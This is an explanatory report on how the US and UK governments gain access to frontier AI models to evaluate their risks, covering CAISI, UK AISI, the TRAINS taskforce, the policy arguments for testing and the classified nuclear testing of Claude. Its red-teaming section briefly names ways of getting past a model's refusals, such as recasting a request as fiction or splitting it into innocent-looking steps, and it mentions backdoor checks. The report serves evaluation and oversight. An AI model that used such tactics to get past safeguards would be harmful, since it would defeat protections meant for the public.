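# Government Access to Frontier AI Models for Risk Evaluation

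## Who tests frontier AI models for governments

Governments test frontier AI models to learn what they can do and how they fail. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may not count as one today. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, build nearly all of them. To examine a model before its public release, officials need evaluation access, meaning permission to run, probe or inspect it for that purpose. This permission must come from the developer or from a law that overrides the developer. The United Kingdom and the United States set up institutes for this work in 2023, and both have relied mostly on developers' consent.

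### Why testing is needed to find a model's abilities

A frontier model has no design drawings from which an engineer could work out its abilities. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the function predicts text well and, later, completes tasks that the developers reward. Developers do not program in abilities such as explaining a chemical synthesis or finding a flaw in software. If training on text and code produces such an ability, it is spread across numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will gain.

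Testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. They may ask it questions with known answers or have it try to break into a simulated company network. They may also measure how much further novices get in a laboratory exercise with the model's help than without it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, said in 2024 that testing had to go beyond performance and accuracy as the risks grew. NIST was then preparing guidelines for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

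A test result depends on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and effort to bring out the most a model can do. Suppose a model can complete a certain cyberattack in one attempt out of ten. A tester who tries once will miss the ability 90 percent of the time, and one who makes ten independent attempts will still miss it about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). A single success therefore proves that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that this tester did not bring it out with the tools and time available.

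Developers also add safeguards to a model. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. In red-teaming, experts try to make a system produce harmful or forbidden results. They might recast a refused request as fiction, or split it into steps that look harmless individually. This measures something different from raw capability, because a model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still contain the knowledge, and anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain it. So developers sometimes give evaluators a reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all of these protections removed.

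Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, when the developer can still retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards, delay it or withhold it. After release the developer has fewer options, and almost none if it has published the model's weights (the numbers set during training), since anyone can then keep a copy. Testing after release is also useful, because users discover tricks that testers didn't think of and developers keep changing the product. Testing methods are not yet settled. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the British institute was still publishing technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

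### The testers

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 2025) sets out its tasks. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It assesses both American and foreign systems, and checks adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a chosen signal. It also helps write voluntary standards.

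Two other tasks on Lutnick's list fit less easily with CAISI's role as an examiner. It is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it is supposed to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. Nothing on the list gives CAISI the power to forbid a release or fine a company.

CAISI is also small, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still serving as acting director. The unit's name also changed after President Donald Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", summarized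 in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October news agencies were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Earlier agreements and evaluations use the old initials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

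A unit of this size cannot employ experts in everything it tests, and some of the knowledge required is secret. Only someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works can judge whether a model's account of one is right, and US law confines much of that knowledge to people with security clearances. To draw on expertise across government, CAISI's predecessor founded and chaired an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. The members jointly develop new tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming exercises in areas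 such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NIST's list of taskforce members does not name NNSA separately, but NNSA oversees three of the national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It has worked with laboratory experts to test whether commercial models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Laboratories with other specialties also take part. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, joined the taskforce at its start (PNNL, 2024).

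The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. It has a seat on the taskforce and a role that no other tester has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director both sets a classified standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The NSA also differs from CAISI in that its own staff could use a model that is good at finding holes in software, as well as measuring the hazard it poses.

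The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models for the British government, which founded it as a research body without a regulator's powers. Its work overlaps with CAISI's but covers more ordinary crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute draws on the National Cyber Security Centre and the defense ministry's science laboratory, much as CAISI draws on the members of TRAINS. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a written statement that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open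 or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). An open model is one whose weights the developer has published. Governments need no permission to test an open model once it is released, so access is harder to get for closed models and for open models before their release.

### How access began and grew

Both institutes date from 2023. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute that November, around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The US AI Safety Institute followed from an executive order that President Joe Biden had signed a few days earlier. At first, neither institute had a standing right to access companies' models. Leading companies had made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about safety and openness, but these were too general to settle which models testers would get, or when.

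The first formal American agreements came on August 29, 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's memorandum of understanding provided for the U.S. AI Safety Institute to receive access to major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that memoranda of this kind are not legally binding. The companies could therefore stop cooperating without breaking any law. The TRAINS Taskforce followed on November 20, 2024.

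In 2025 both governments took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names. Kyle announced the UK AI Security Institute on February 14, at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute's work would not change, though the government added that it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In the same press release, the government announced a separate agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude, the company's AI model, in public services. The agreement made Britain a possible customer of a company whose models it tested, although a different government unit handled the partnership.

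When Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI on June 3, 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI continued to evaluate models, though many observers had expected testing to decline. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions a published evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek among CAISI's work from this period.

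On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out related research. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through TRAINS. The agreements support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations Lutnick had assigned to CAISI eleven months earlier. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements' stated purposes include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic remained partners under updated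 memoranda. Meta had not joined by June 24, when Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was still urging the company to do so.

NIST also reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure shows that access had become routine, but it is weaker evidence about anything else. An afternoon of testing and a month of expert red-teaming could each count as one evaluation, and NIST did not list the models or say how many tests took place before release. It also did not report how often developers changed a model because of what the testers found.

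ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing. The US road-safety regulator crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyzes the data and shares them with the public, then sets national safety standards. Because one agency does both the testing and the rulemaking, results can lead quickly to rules. With frontier models, the government depends on the developer for the model it wants to test, and CAISI has no power to turn a bad result into a rule. This raises two separate questions: whether access to frontier models improves a government's evaluation of their risks and, if it does, whether better evaluation improves regulation.

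## Why governments are said to need to test and use the models they regulate

Two arguments link a government's access to frontier models with the quality of its rules. The testing argument is that governments must test frontier models themselves to regulate them well. The use argument is that officials must also use the models in their own agencies. Advocates often make both arguments together, but a person can accept one and reject the other. A government could test every new model in a secure laboratory while forbidding its staff to use any of them, or buy a chatbot for every civil servant without learning whether the model helps people make weapons.

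### The testing argument and its premises

Advocates rarely set out the testing argument in full. Its premises are:

1. Good rules need accurate knowledge of what models can do.
2. Developers know more about their models than governments do, and have reasons to report selectively.
3. Judging some dangers takes knowledge or powers that only states hold.
4. Direct testing closes the gap between what developers know and what governments know better than the alternatives do.

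The argument depends mostly on the claim about direct testing. Someone who accepts only that making rules requires knowledge, and that developers hold most of it, could conclude that the law should force developers to disclose more or admit private inspectors. The claim about state knowledge also supports government testing, but only for the dangers it covers.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for government testing of AI, two years before the UK or US had a testing institute. Companies were releasing facial recognition, deepfake tools and recommendation systems faster than governments could study them. Officials learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard. Governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads,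 but they had no similar measurements for AI.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to check AI systems already in use for bias, reliability in unfamiliar conditions and possible misuse. They also wanted governments to track which research fields attract the most papers, how fast scores on standard tests rise, and how much data and computing power go into the largest models. This was meant to give governments early warning. If work on AI for cyberattacks suddenly increased, for example, a government could spend more on defense before the technique spread.

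Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 an academic audit called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems in 2019 and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark proposed making such occasional audits continuous, because companies keep retraining their products and old results may no longer hold.

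They thought governments should do much of this in-house. Officials could then choose measurements that fit the decisions they had to make, and the state would gain technically skilled staff who could advise other departments. Outside researchers could still do some of the work, provided the government set the objectives and kept the core data and tools. Without this capacity, they predicted, companies would release harmful products that governments had no means to address, and surprised legislators would pass hurried and imprecise laws. Industry would also fund measurement schemes that served its commercial interests.

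The proposal asked for much less access than governments have since obtained. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that officials would analyze commercially available systems and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, cover unreleased models and often versions with reduced safeguards. The 2021 paper therefore supports the need for skilled measurement inside government, but testing before release needs a further reason, usually that some harms could follow a release too quickly for anyone to correct it.

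Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked there when he co-wrote the paper. In March 2026 the company announced that he would become its Head of Public Benefit and lead the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of advanced AI on society. Anthropic submits its models to government testers. A bad result could embarrass the company or delay a product, while a good one could reassure customers. Anthropic could also benefit because smaller rivals might find testing harder to afford. These interests do not refute the argument, but they are a reason to look for support from people outside the industry.

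### Building the ability to regulate before writing rules

A more recent version of the argument rests on timing. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
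- Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, or what would be the best response.
- A technology with such military importance will sooner or later need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

If all four hold, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start hiring and training too late. Winter and Bullock want developers to report more to governments, protection for employees who report risks, outside audits and much better pay for technical staff. They also want more government testing, both for its results and for the practice it gives officials in running evaluations and handling secrets. In the United States, they would start by writing CAISI into law, widening its mandate and funding it properly.

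Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on these measures. A measure is worth its cost C if the chance p that it helps, multiplied by the benefit B, exceeds C. When B is a better outcome from something as large as the industrial revolution, even p = 0.05 justifies any realistic budget. The calculation depends heavily on continued AI progress, and Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would prove redundant if it stalled.

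Their examples of badly timed law also support the premise that rulemaking requires accurate knowledge. Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but personal computers soon made the act mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

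Critics of this strategy worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that gathering information, testing models and hiring experts are modest powers, which elected officials can supervise. In his newsletter, Import AI, Clark agreed with all their recommendations but had doubts about this reply, writing that a motivated government can turn an authority into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined. The expected-value calculation doesn't answer this worry, because it counts only financial costs and not the harm an abusive government could do. Winter and Bullock take that harm seriously and therefore decline to recommend wider emergency powers, but they think skill in safety evaluation is quite unlikely in itself to help a government abuse its citizens. Their view is more plausible for chemistry tests than for cybersecurity,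 where the skills needed to measure an attack overlap with those needed to carry one out.

### Whether good rules depend on knowing the models

A regulator might not need detailed knowledge of models if it regulated companies instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a law that would apply to any firm spending, for example, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a firm might have to guard its technical secrets, screen employees who could sabotage its systems and monitor how its staff use unreleased models. Regulators could tell from a firm's accounts whether the law covered it, without first agreeing on what its newest model could do.

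Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se," because safety often depends on the systems around it. The same model can perform much better when it has more computing time to work on a question, or when engineers connect it to other software. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a capable agent and the other contains restricted biological information.

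Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach settles which companies the law covers, but officials must still decide what those companies should do. How much security a company needs, for example, depends on what a thief could do with its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Officials therefore still need to know what the models can do, but they also need to know about a company's security and internal practices, which a test of the model alone would miss.

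### What developers know and what they report

Developers have months with a model before anyone outside sees it, and they use some models internally that they have not released. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into an internal system, what it can do and how the company uses it to show that a law covers it. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

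A company can report selectively without lying, because it decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into elicitation and which results to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders relying on public information often can't tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. The law can make this worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if strict rules applied only to models proven to have dangerous properties, developers would have an incentive not to look for them.

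Mandatory disclosure is the most obvious and least burdensome remedy. California's SB 53 (not the vetoed SB 1047) and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York also makes developers register, so the state knows whom it is overseeing. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

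Disclosure laws narrow the gap in knowledge between companies and officials, but officials still need a way to check what they receive. Companies also can't disclose the results of tests they never ran. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They drew on the history of consumer products and energy, where they saw advantages in using an industry's expertise while independently checking its safety claims. For AI, they favored combining disclosure with outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release.

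A deeper objection is that developers themselves know too little about their models. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that people inside AI companies are still learning what their own systems can do. She uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. A casino knows the odds on a roulette wheel, but nobody has comparable odds for an AI ability that no one has yet thought of. On Howell's view, a regulator who demands a risk plan may therefore get one that covers the wrong dangers. Koonin (2026), a physicist and former Energy Department official, agrees in *Regulating AI Development* that AI systems do things their builders don't fully understand.

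This objection is stronger against disclosure than against testing. A reporting law can't reveal an ability that developers haven't discovered, but a new team of testers with different expertise might find it, as well as check what developers already know. Howell's point still limits how much a clean result is worth, because testers find mainly what they think to look for. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, arguing that oversight requires an overseer who can independently evaluate the system, which would no longer be possible if an AI system's abilities exceeded the overseer's. Direct access to the model would then not be enough.

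### Dangers that need a state to judge them

The case for government testers is strongest where the relevant knowledge is secret, as with nuclear weapons. Governments also have intelligence about what hostile states are trying to build or steal, which affects how much a model's ability matters. Whittlestone and Clark noted in 2021 that some security monitoring would depend on classified data.

Governments also have legal powers that private groups lack. Winter and Bullock imagine AI companies agreeing on excellent safety standards, one of which later becomes vital to national security. If a company then refuses to follow that standard, the others can't force it to. This is a good argument for governments keeping the power to regulate, but a weaker one for governments doing their own testing, since they can enforce a standard using someone else's evidence.

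Governments could also give private experts security clearance to see secrets. The state would still largely control the testing, because it would decide what each expert learned and would have to judge their conclusions. A more serious limit on the argument from state knowledge is that most of the risks on officials' lists don't depend on secrets. Academics and companies can study fraud, biased decisions and much of cybersecurity as well as a ministry can. The argument therefore supports a specialized government role in testing for risks that involve secrets, but doesn't show that governments need to do the rest of the testing themselves.

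### Direct testing compared with the alternatives

The most developed alternative is private auditing. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, to examine a company's models, security, training processes and internal decisions. They prefer this to letting companies assess themselves or relying entirely on governments for the expertise and speed required. They define four levels of assurance for audits. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors would get more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but auditors don't yet have the technical or organizational means to work at levels 3 and 4.

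Another version would place assessors inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting them now and let them examine at least the alignment of models and the monitoring and security controls on AI agents used internally. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control over them. They could take serious concerns to government if other mechanisms failed. Unlike a team that tests a finished model, embedded assessors could observe a company's daily work and check whether it follows its own rules.

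Private evaluators have two main weaknesses, limited access and limited independence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still get inconsistent access, information they often can't verify, and days instead of weeks for their work. Auditors whose income depends on the companies they audit also have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body to audit the auditors. They model that body on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies, and the government would approve its standards.

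Developers don't pay government testers, but they still control what those testers see. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer that could leave a bad result out of a report could also give officials less time with the model or a less revealing version of it.

A government could also hire outside experts as needed, and Whittlestone and Clark accept this for some of the work. But experts are scarce. Howell points out that developers and regulators compete for the same people, and Winter and Bullock say private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. This shortage makes it hard to build a large permanent staff. It also makes contracting risky, because an agency without its own experts may be unable to choose a good contractor or notice a bad report.

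Every kind of tester has trouble keeping up with changes to AI systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate on the day of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model, the software around it or the way people use it. If a developer updates a model every six weeks and testers need four weeks to report, their results describe the current version for only two weeks out of six. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when its assumptions fail, and combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring. Whittlestone and Clark likewise distinguish measurement from monitoring, which repeats a measurement over time. Both approaches are sound in principle, but they require a permanent team with continuing access, which a unit as small as CAISI would struggle to provide for every major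 model.

Koonin doubts that formal safety tests before release can work, because the risks are broad, each model has many uses and development is fast. He would instead require American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, red-teaming results and incidents, and to let a designated government body inspect them in confidence. His objection is strong against a pass-or-fail examination but weaker against testing to gather information, since officials can learn from a test without making it a condition of release. His plan would also need officials who could tell a thorough red-teaming record from a superficial one, and he warns that developers can meet documentation requirements only for show.

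*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining disclosure and direct testing in stages. Companies would share their own test results. Independent bodies such as the government institutes would later add their own tests without replacing company disclosure, and regulators might eventually use this evidence to decide whether models can be released.

The claim that direct testing is better than the alternatives is therefore too strong as a general rule. Private auditors with equal access can probably match government testers in most fields, and embedded assessors can see things that neither would find by examining only the model. A more defensible claim is that a government needs enough testing skill of its own to check other people's work, and must do the testing itself where secrets are involved. Winter and Bullock observe that even the best-known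 proposals for private AI regulation, including one that Clark co-wrote, rely on a competent government office to license or supervise the private regulators.

### The use argument

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes the fullest case for government use of AI. Her essay, published by the research organization Forethought, concerns the US federal government, which she believes is falling behind the private sector. When she wrote, private job listings were four times more likely than public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the federal total suggested. Her argument has three main premises:

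1. Advanced AI will create problems too fast and too complex for a government working at its present speed.
2. A government that uses much weaker tools than the companies it oversees will lose the ability to supervise them.
3. Agencies can't adopt AI both quickly and safely in an emergency, because buying systems, training staff and reorganizing data take years.

Vaintrob concludes that agencies should begin adopting AI now and proceed steadily. In her regulatory examples, the office that enforces export controls could monitor compliance automatically, the securities regulator could scan for early signs of market manipulation, and NIST could test new AI systems more quickly. Each agency would use AI to supervise better, whereas the popular claim is that officials must use AI to understand it. Vaintrob does expect steady adoption to build expertise, and she warns that agencies without experienced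 staff will be worse at comparing products and overseeing suppliers. But her argument depends mainly on how much work a government can do and how fast.

She worries about slow adoption partly because she expects the gap between companies and agencies to widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience that help them use the next system better. Agencies have old computers, complicated purchasing rules and employees who gain little from taking risks. If AI products spread through the economy while regulators still review documents by hand, companies might take a growing number of important actions that no official understands. Groups with better AI could also lobby more effectively, and one part of the government could gain power over the others just because it could handle more work.

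Vaintrob also opposes rushed adoption. People who control a government's AI systems could shape how the systems behave, reach sensitive data through them or use them to avoid democratic checks. Agencies might automate work that the systems aren't reliable enough to do, and other countries could treat rapid American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. She most fears that a government that delays for years will adopt everything at once after a crisis, when it has the least time for testing and the least bargaining power with suppliers. She therefore recommends investing early in technical staff, in-house testing and backup systems, and she wants clear limits on acceptable uses.

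She prefers that the government do the testing, but she has a backup plan in case it never catches up. That plan includes independent auditors who could work on the government's behalf or entirely without its support.

### Dependence on suppliers and the need to be a user

American agencies have adopted AI quickly since 2023, at least by their own count. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish:

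| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reported uses in 2023 | 710, from 21 agencies |
| Reported uses in 2025 | more than 3,600, from 41 agencies |
| Growth from 2024 to 2025 | 69 percent |
| Share from large agencies in 2025 | 76 percent |
| Share from the 11 small agencies in 2025 | 2 percent |
| Uses still in pilot or pre-deployment, where the stage is known | nearly 60 percent |
| Fully deployed uses involving contractors, where the developer is known | 72 percent |

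These figures give little information about frontier models specifically, since the inventories cover many kinds of AI, and some offices listed ordinary statistical software. Part of the growth is probably due to clearer reporting instructions. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies need not list national-security or research uses, so the inventories leave out the NSA and probably much of the work closest to frontier-model testing. They suggest that Vaintrob was right about uneven adoption, but they can't confirm her forecast of a widening gap because they don't cover private companies.

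The role of contractors strengthens the objection that using AI models makes governments dependent on the companies that supply them. An agency that builds its daily work around one company's model will find it hard to switch, and a regulator may hesitate to penalize a company whose product the rest of the government needs. Vaintrob raises this danger herself and suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. That would help with individual conflicts of interest, but it would do less about a whole government's reluctance to lose an essential supplier.

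Governments can also put pressure on developers. Winter and Bullock cite the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appeared to abuse wartime powers to punish the company for its position in contract talks. A developer that fears losing contracts or harsher retaliation may be less frank with government evaluators.

Brookings also found signs that agencies were adopting AI faster than they were learning to control it. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risks. Since the start of that year, federal agencies had posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise. The incomplete risk records suggest that using AI does not automatically make agencies good at overseeing it.

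Critics can also deny that a regulator needs to use the models itself. Everyday use shows how a model behaves on ordinary tasks. An office that summarizes letters with a chatbot will notice invented facts and learn how readily tired employees trust them, but it won't find out whether the chatbot can help design a pathogen, because nobody there will test for that. Testers deliberately search for rare and extreme behavior. A regulator can also learn about everyday failures from surveys, complaints and incident reports.

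A defender of the use argument can accept these points about knowledge and still argue that a regulator may need AI to handle its workload, such as reading thousands of pages of technical records in time. This argument is convincing, but it supports a narrower policy than government-wide adoption. An agency could use AI for specific supervisory tasks, avoid relying on a company it regulates, and run an open model on its own computers where that is good enough.

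### How regulators of drugs and aircraft manage

Older regulatory agencies show that good oversight doesn't always require direct testing and seldom requires using the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't run the clinical trials it bases approvals on. Drug companies run or pay for them, and the agency's scientists examine the data and can inspect the trial sites, but they don't need to use the drugs themselves. The system works because companies can't legally sell a new drug until they've given the FDA enough evidence to approve it.

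The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does more of its own testing. Its pilots fly new types of aircraft before certification, although it also authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA about new flight-control software. The case supports the premise that companies report selectively. It also shows that a regulator with strong legal powers and its own pilots can test a product directly and still fail to examine the part that makes it dangerous.

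AI models differ from drugs in several ways. A drug has a fixed composition and an intended use, and Koonin notes that regulators can test how it works, whereas a frontier model has millions of uses, many of which its developer never imagined. Drug development is also slow and follows much the same process from year to year. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a drug already on the market doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later, but a developer can change an AI product overnight. Regulators of medicine and aviation can also draw on methods agreed over decades. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the standard clinical trial, so officials who have never tested a model would struggle to specify what evidence a company should provide. This is probably the best reason for AI regulators to do more direct testing than the FDA does.

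Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a comparison with banks, which regulators supervise continuously because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Koonin sees merit in this too, but notes that banks can't easily escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. He rejects the comparison with nuclear inspections because inspectors can count uranium and photograph an enrichment plant, whereas model weights can cross a border in seconds without leaving a trace.

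### What evidence would support or weaken each argument

The strongest evidence for government testing would be cases in which government testers found a serious danger that the developer had missed or concealed, and that private evaluators with equal access had also missed. A fair comparison would give government and private teams the same model, tools and time. An agency could also plant a known flaw in a model and count how many teams found it, which would show whether finding no problems meant that the model was safe or that the test was weak. If private teams did equally well outside the classified fields, the case for government testing would apply only to those fields. It would weaken further if most findings were out of date before officials could act on them, or if the developers had already reported the same problems.

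The best way to test the argument that governments need to use the models they regulate would be to compare similar agencies that adopted AI at different speeds. The argument would be stronger if the faster adopters caught more violations, understood developers' claims better or responded sooner to new problems without a rise in serious errors. The claim that officials learn about AI by using it would need separate evidence, such as regulators who use the models predicting their failures better than equally trained colleagues who don't. The argument would be weaker if agencies treated companies that also supply the government leniently, or if regulators who rarely use frontier models supervised them just as well. A growing number of AI uses would not show which of these outcomes had occurred.

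## Nuclear-risk testing with the US national laboratories

An AI company can do less on its own about nuclear weapons than about most other dangers that concern officials, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in 2025 the two built a tool that flags worrying conversations about nuclear topics. If some dangers do require a government to evaluate them, nuclear testing should provide the clearest evidence of that.

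### Secrets that the law creates automatically

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy, except for anything the government has since declassified. Most other government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, on the government's reading of the act, it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works outside government and has read only public sources.

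A court considered this idea in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and relied on unclassified reading and interviews. The government still argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge temporarily blocked it. Officials dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on how far the law reaches. A language model trained on much of the public internet might, as Morland did, combine scattered public facts into something that officials consider secret.

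A company without cleared experts can't verify its model's answer to a question such as how to shape the explosives around a plutonium core. Its testers might raise the alarm over physics that any undergraduate learns, or miss an unremarkable-looking sentence that solves a problem weapons programs spent years on. Hiring retired weapons designers wouldn't fix this, because their duty of secrecy continues after they leave. They couldn't tell uncleared colleagues which answers were correct, and their score sheet might itself be Restricted Data.

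Other companies have run into the same barrier. In early 2025, OpenAI said in system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) that it had tested nuclear knowledge using only unclassified information and would need the Energy Department's help for a full evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security specialists that year. According to the forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the experts warned at the outset that progress was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The forum therefore studied the security of civilian nuclear sites instead of weapons design.

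### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

NNSA and Anthropic addressed the problem by bringing the model to the people who held the classified information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published in November 2024, revealed that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. The agency then began testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, in a pilot program due to run through February 2025. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a Top Secret environment before.

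The location mattered because a tester's questions can reveal as much as a model's answers. If a weapons scientist corrects one figure in a reply and accepts another, anyone who reads the exchange learns which figure was right. On ordinary company servers, Anthropic's staff or a hacker might read it. A classified system restricts the conversation to cleared people, and any Restricted Data Claude produced would be on a computer approved to hold it.

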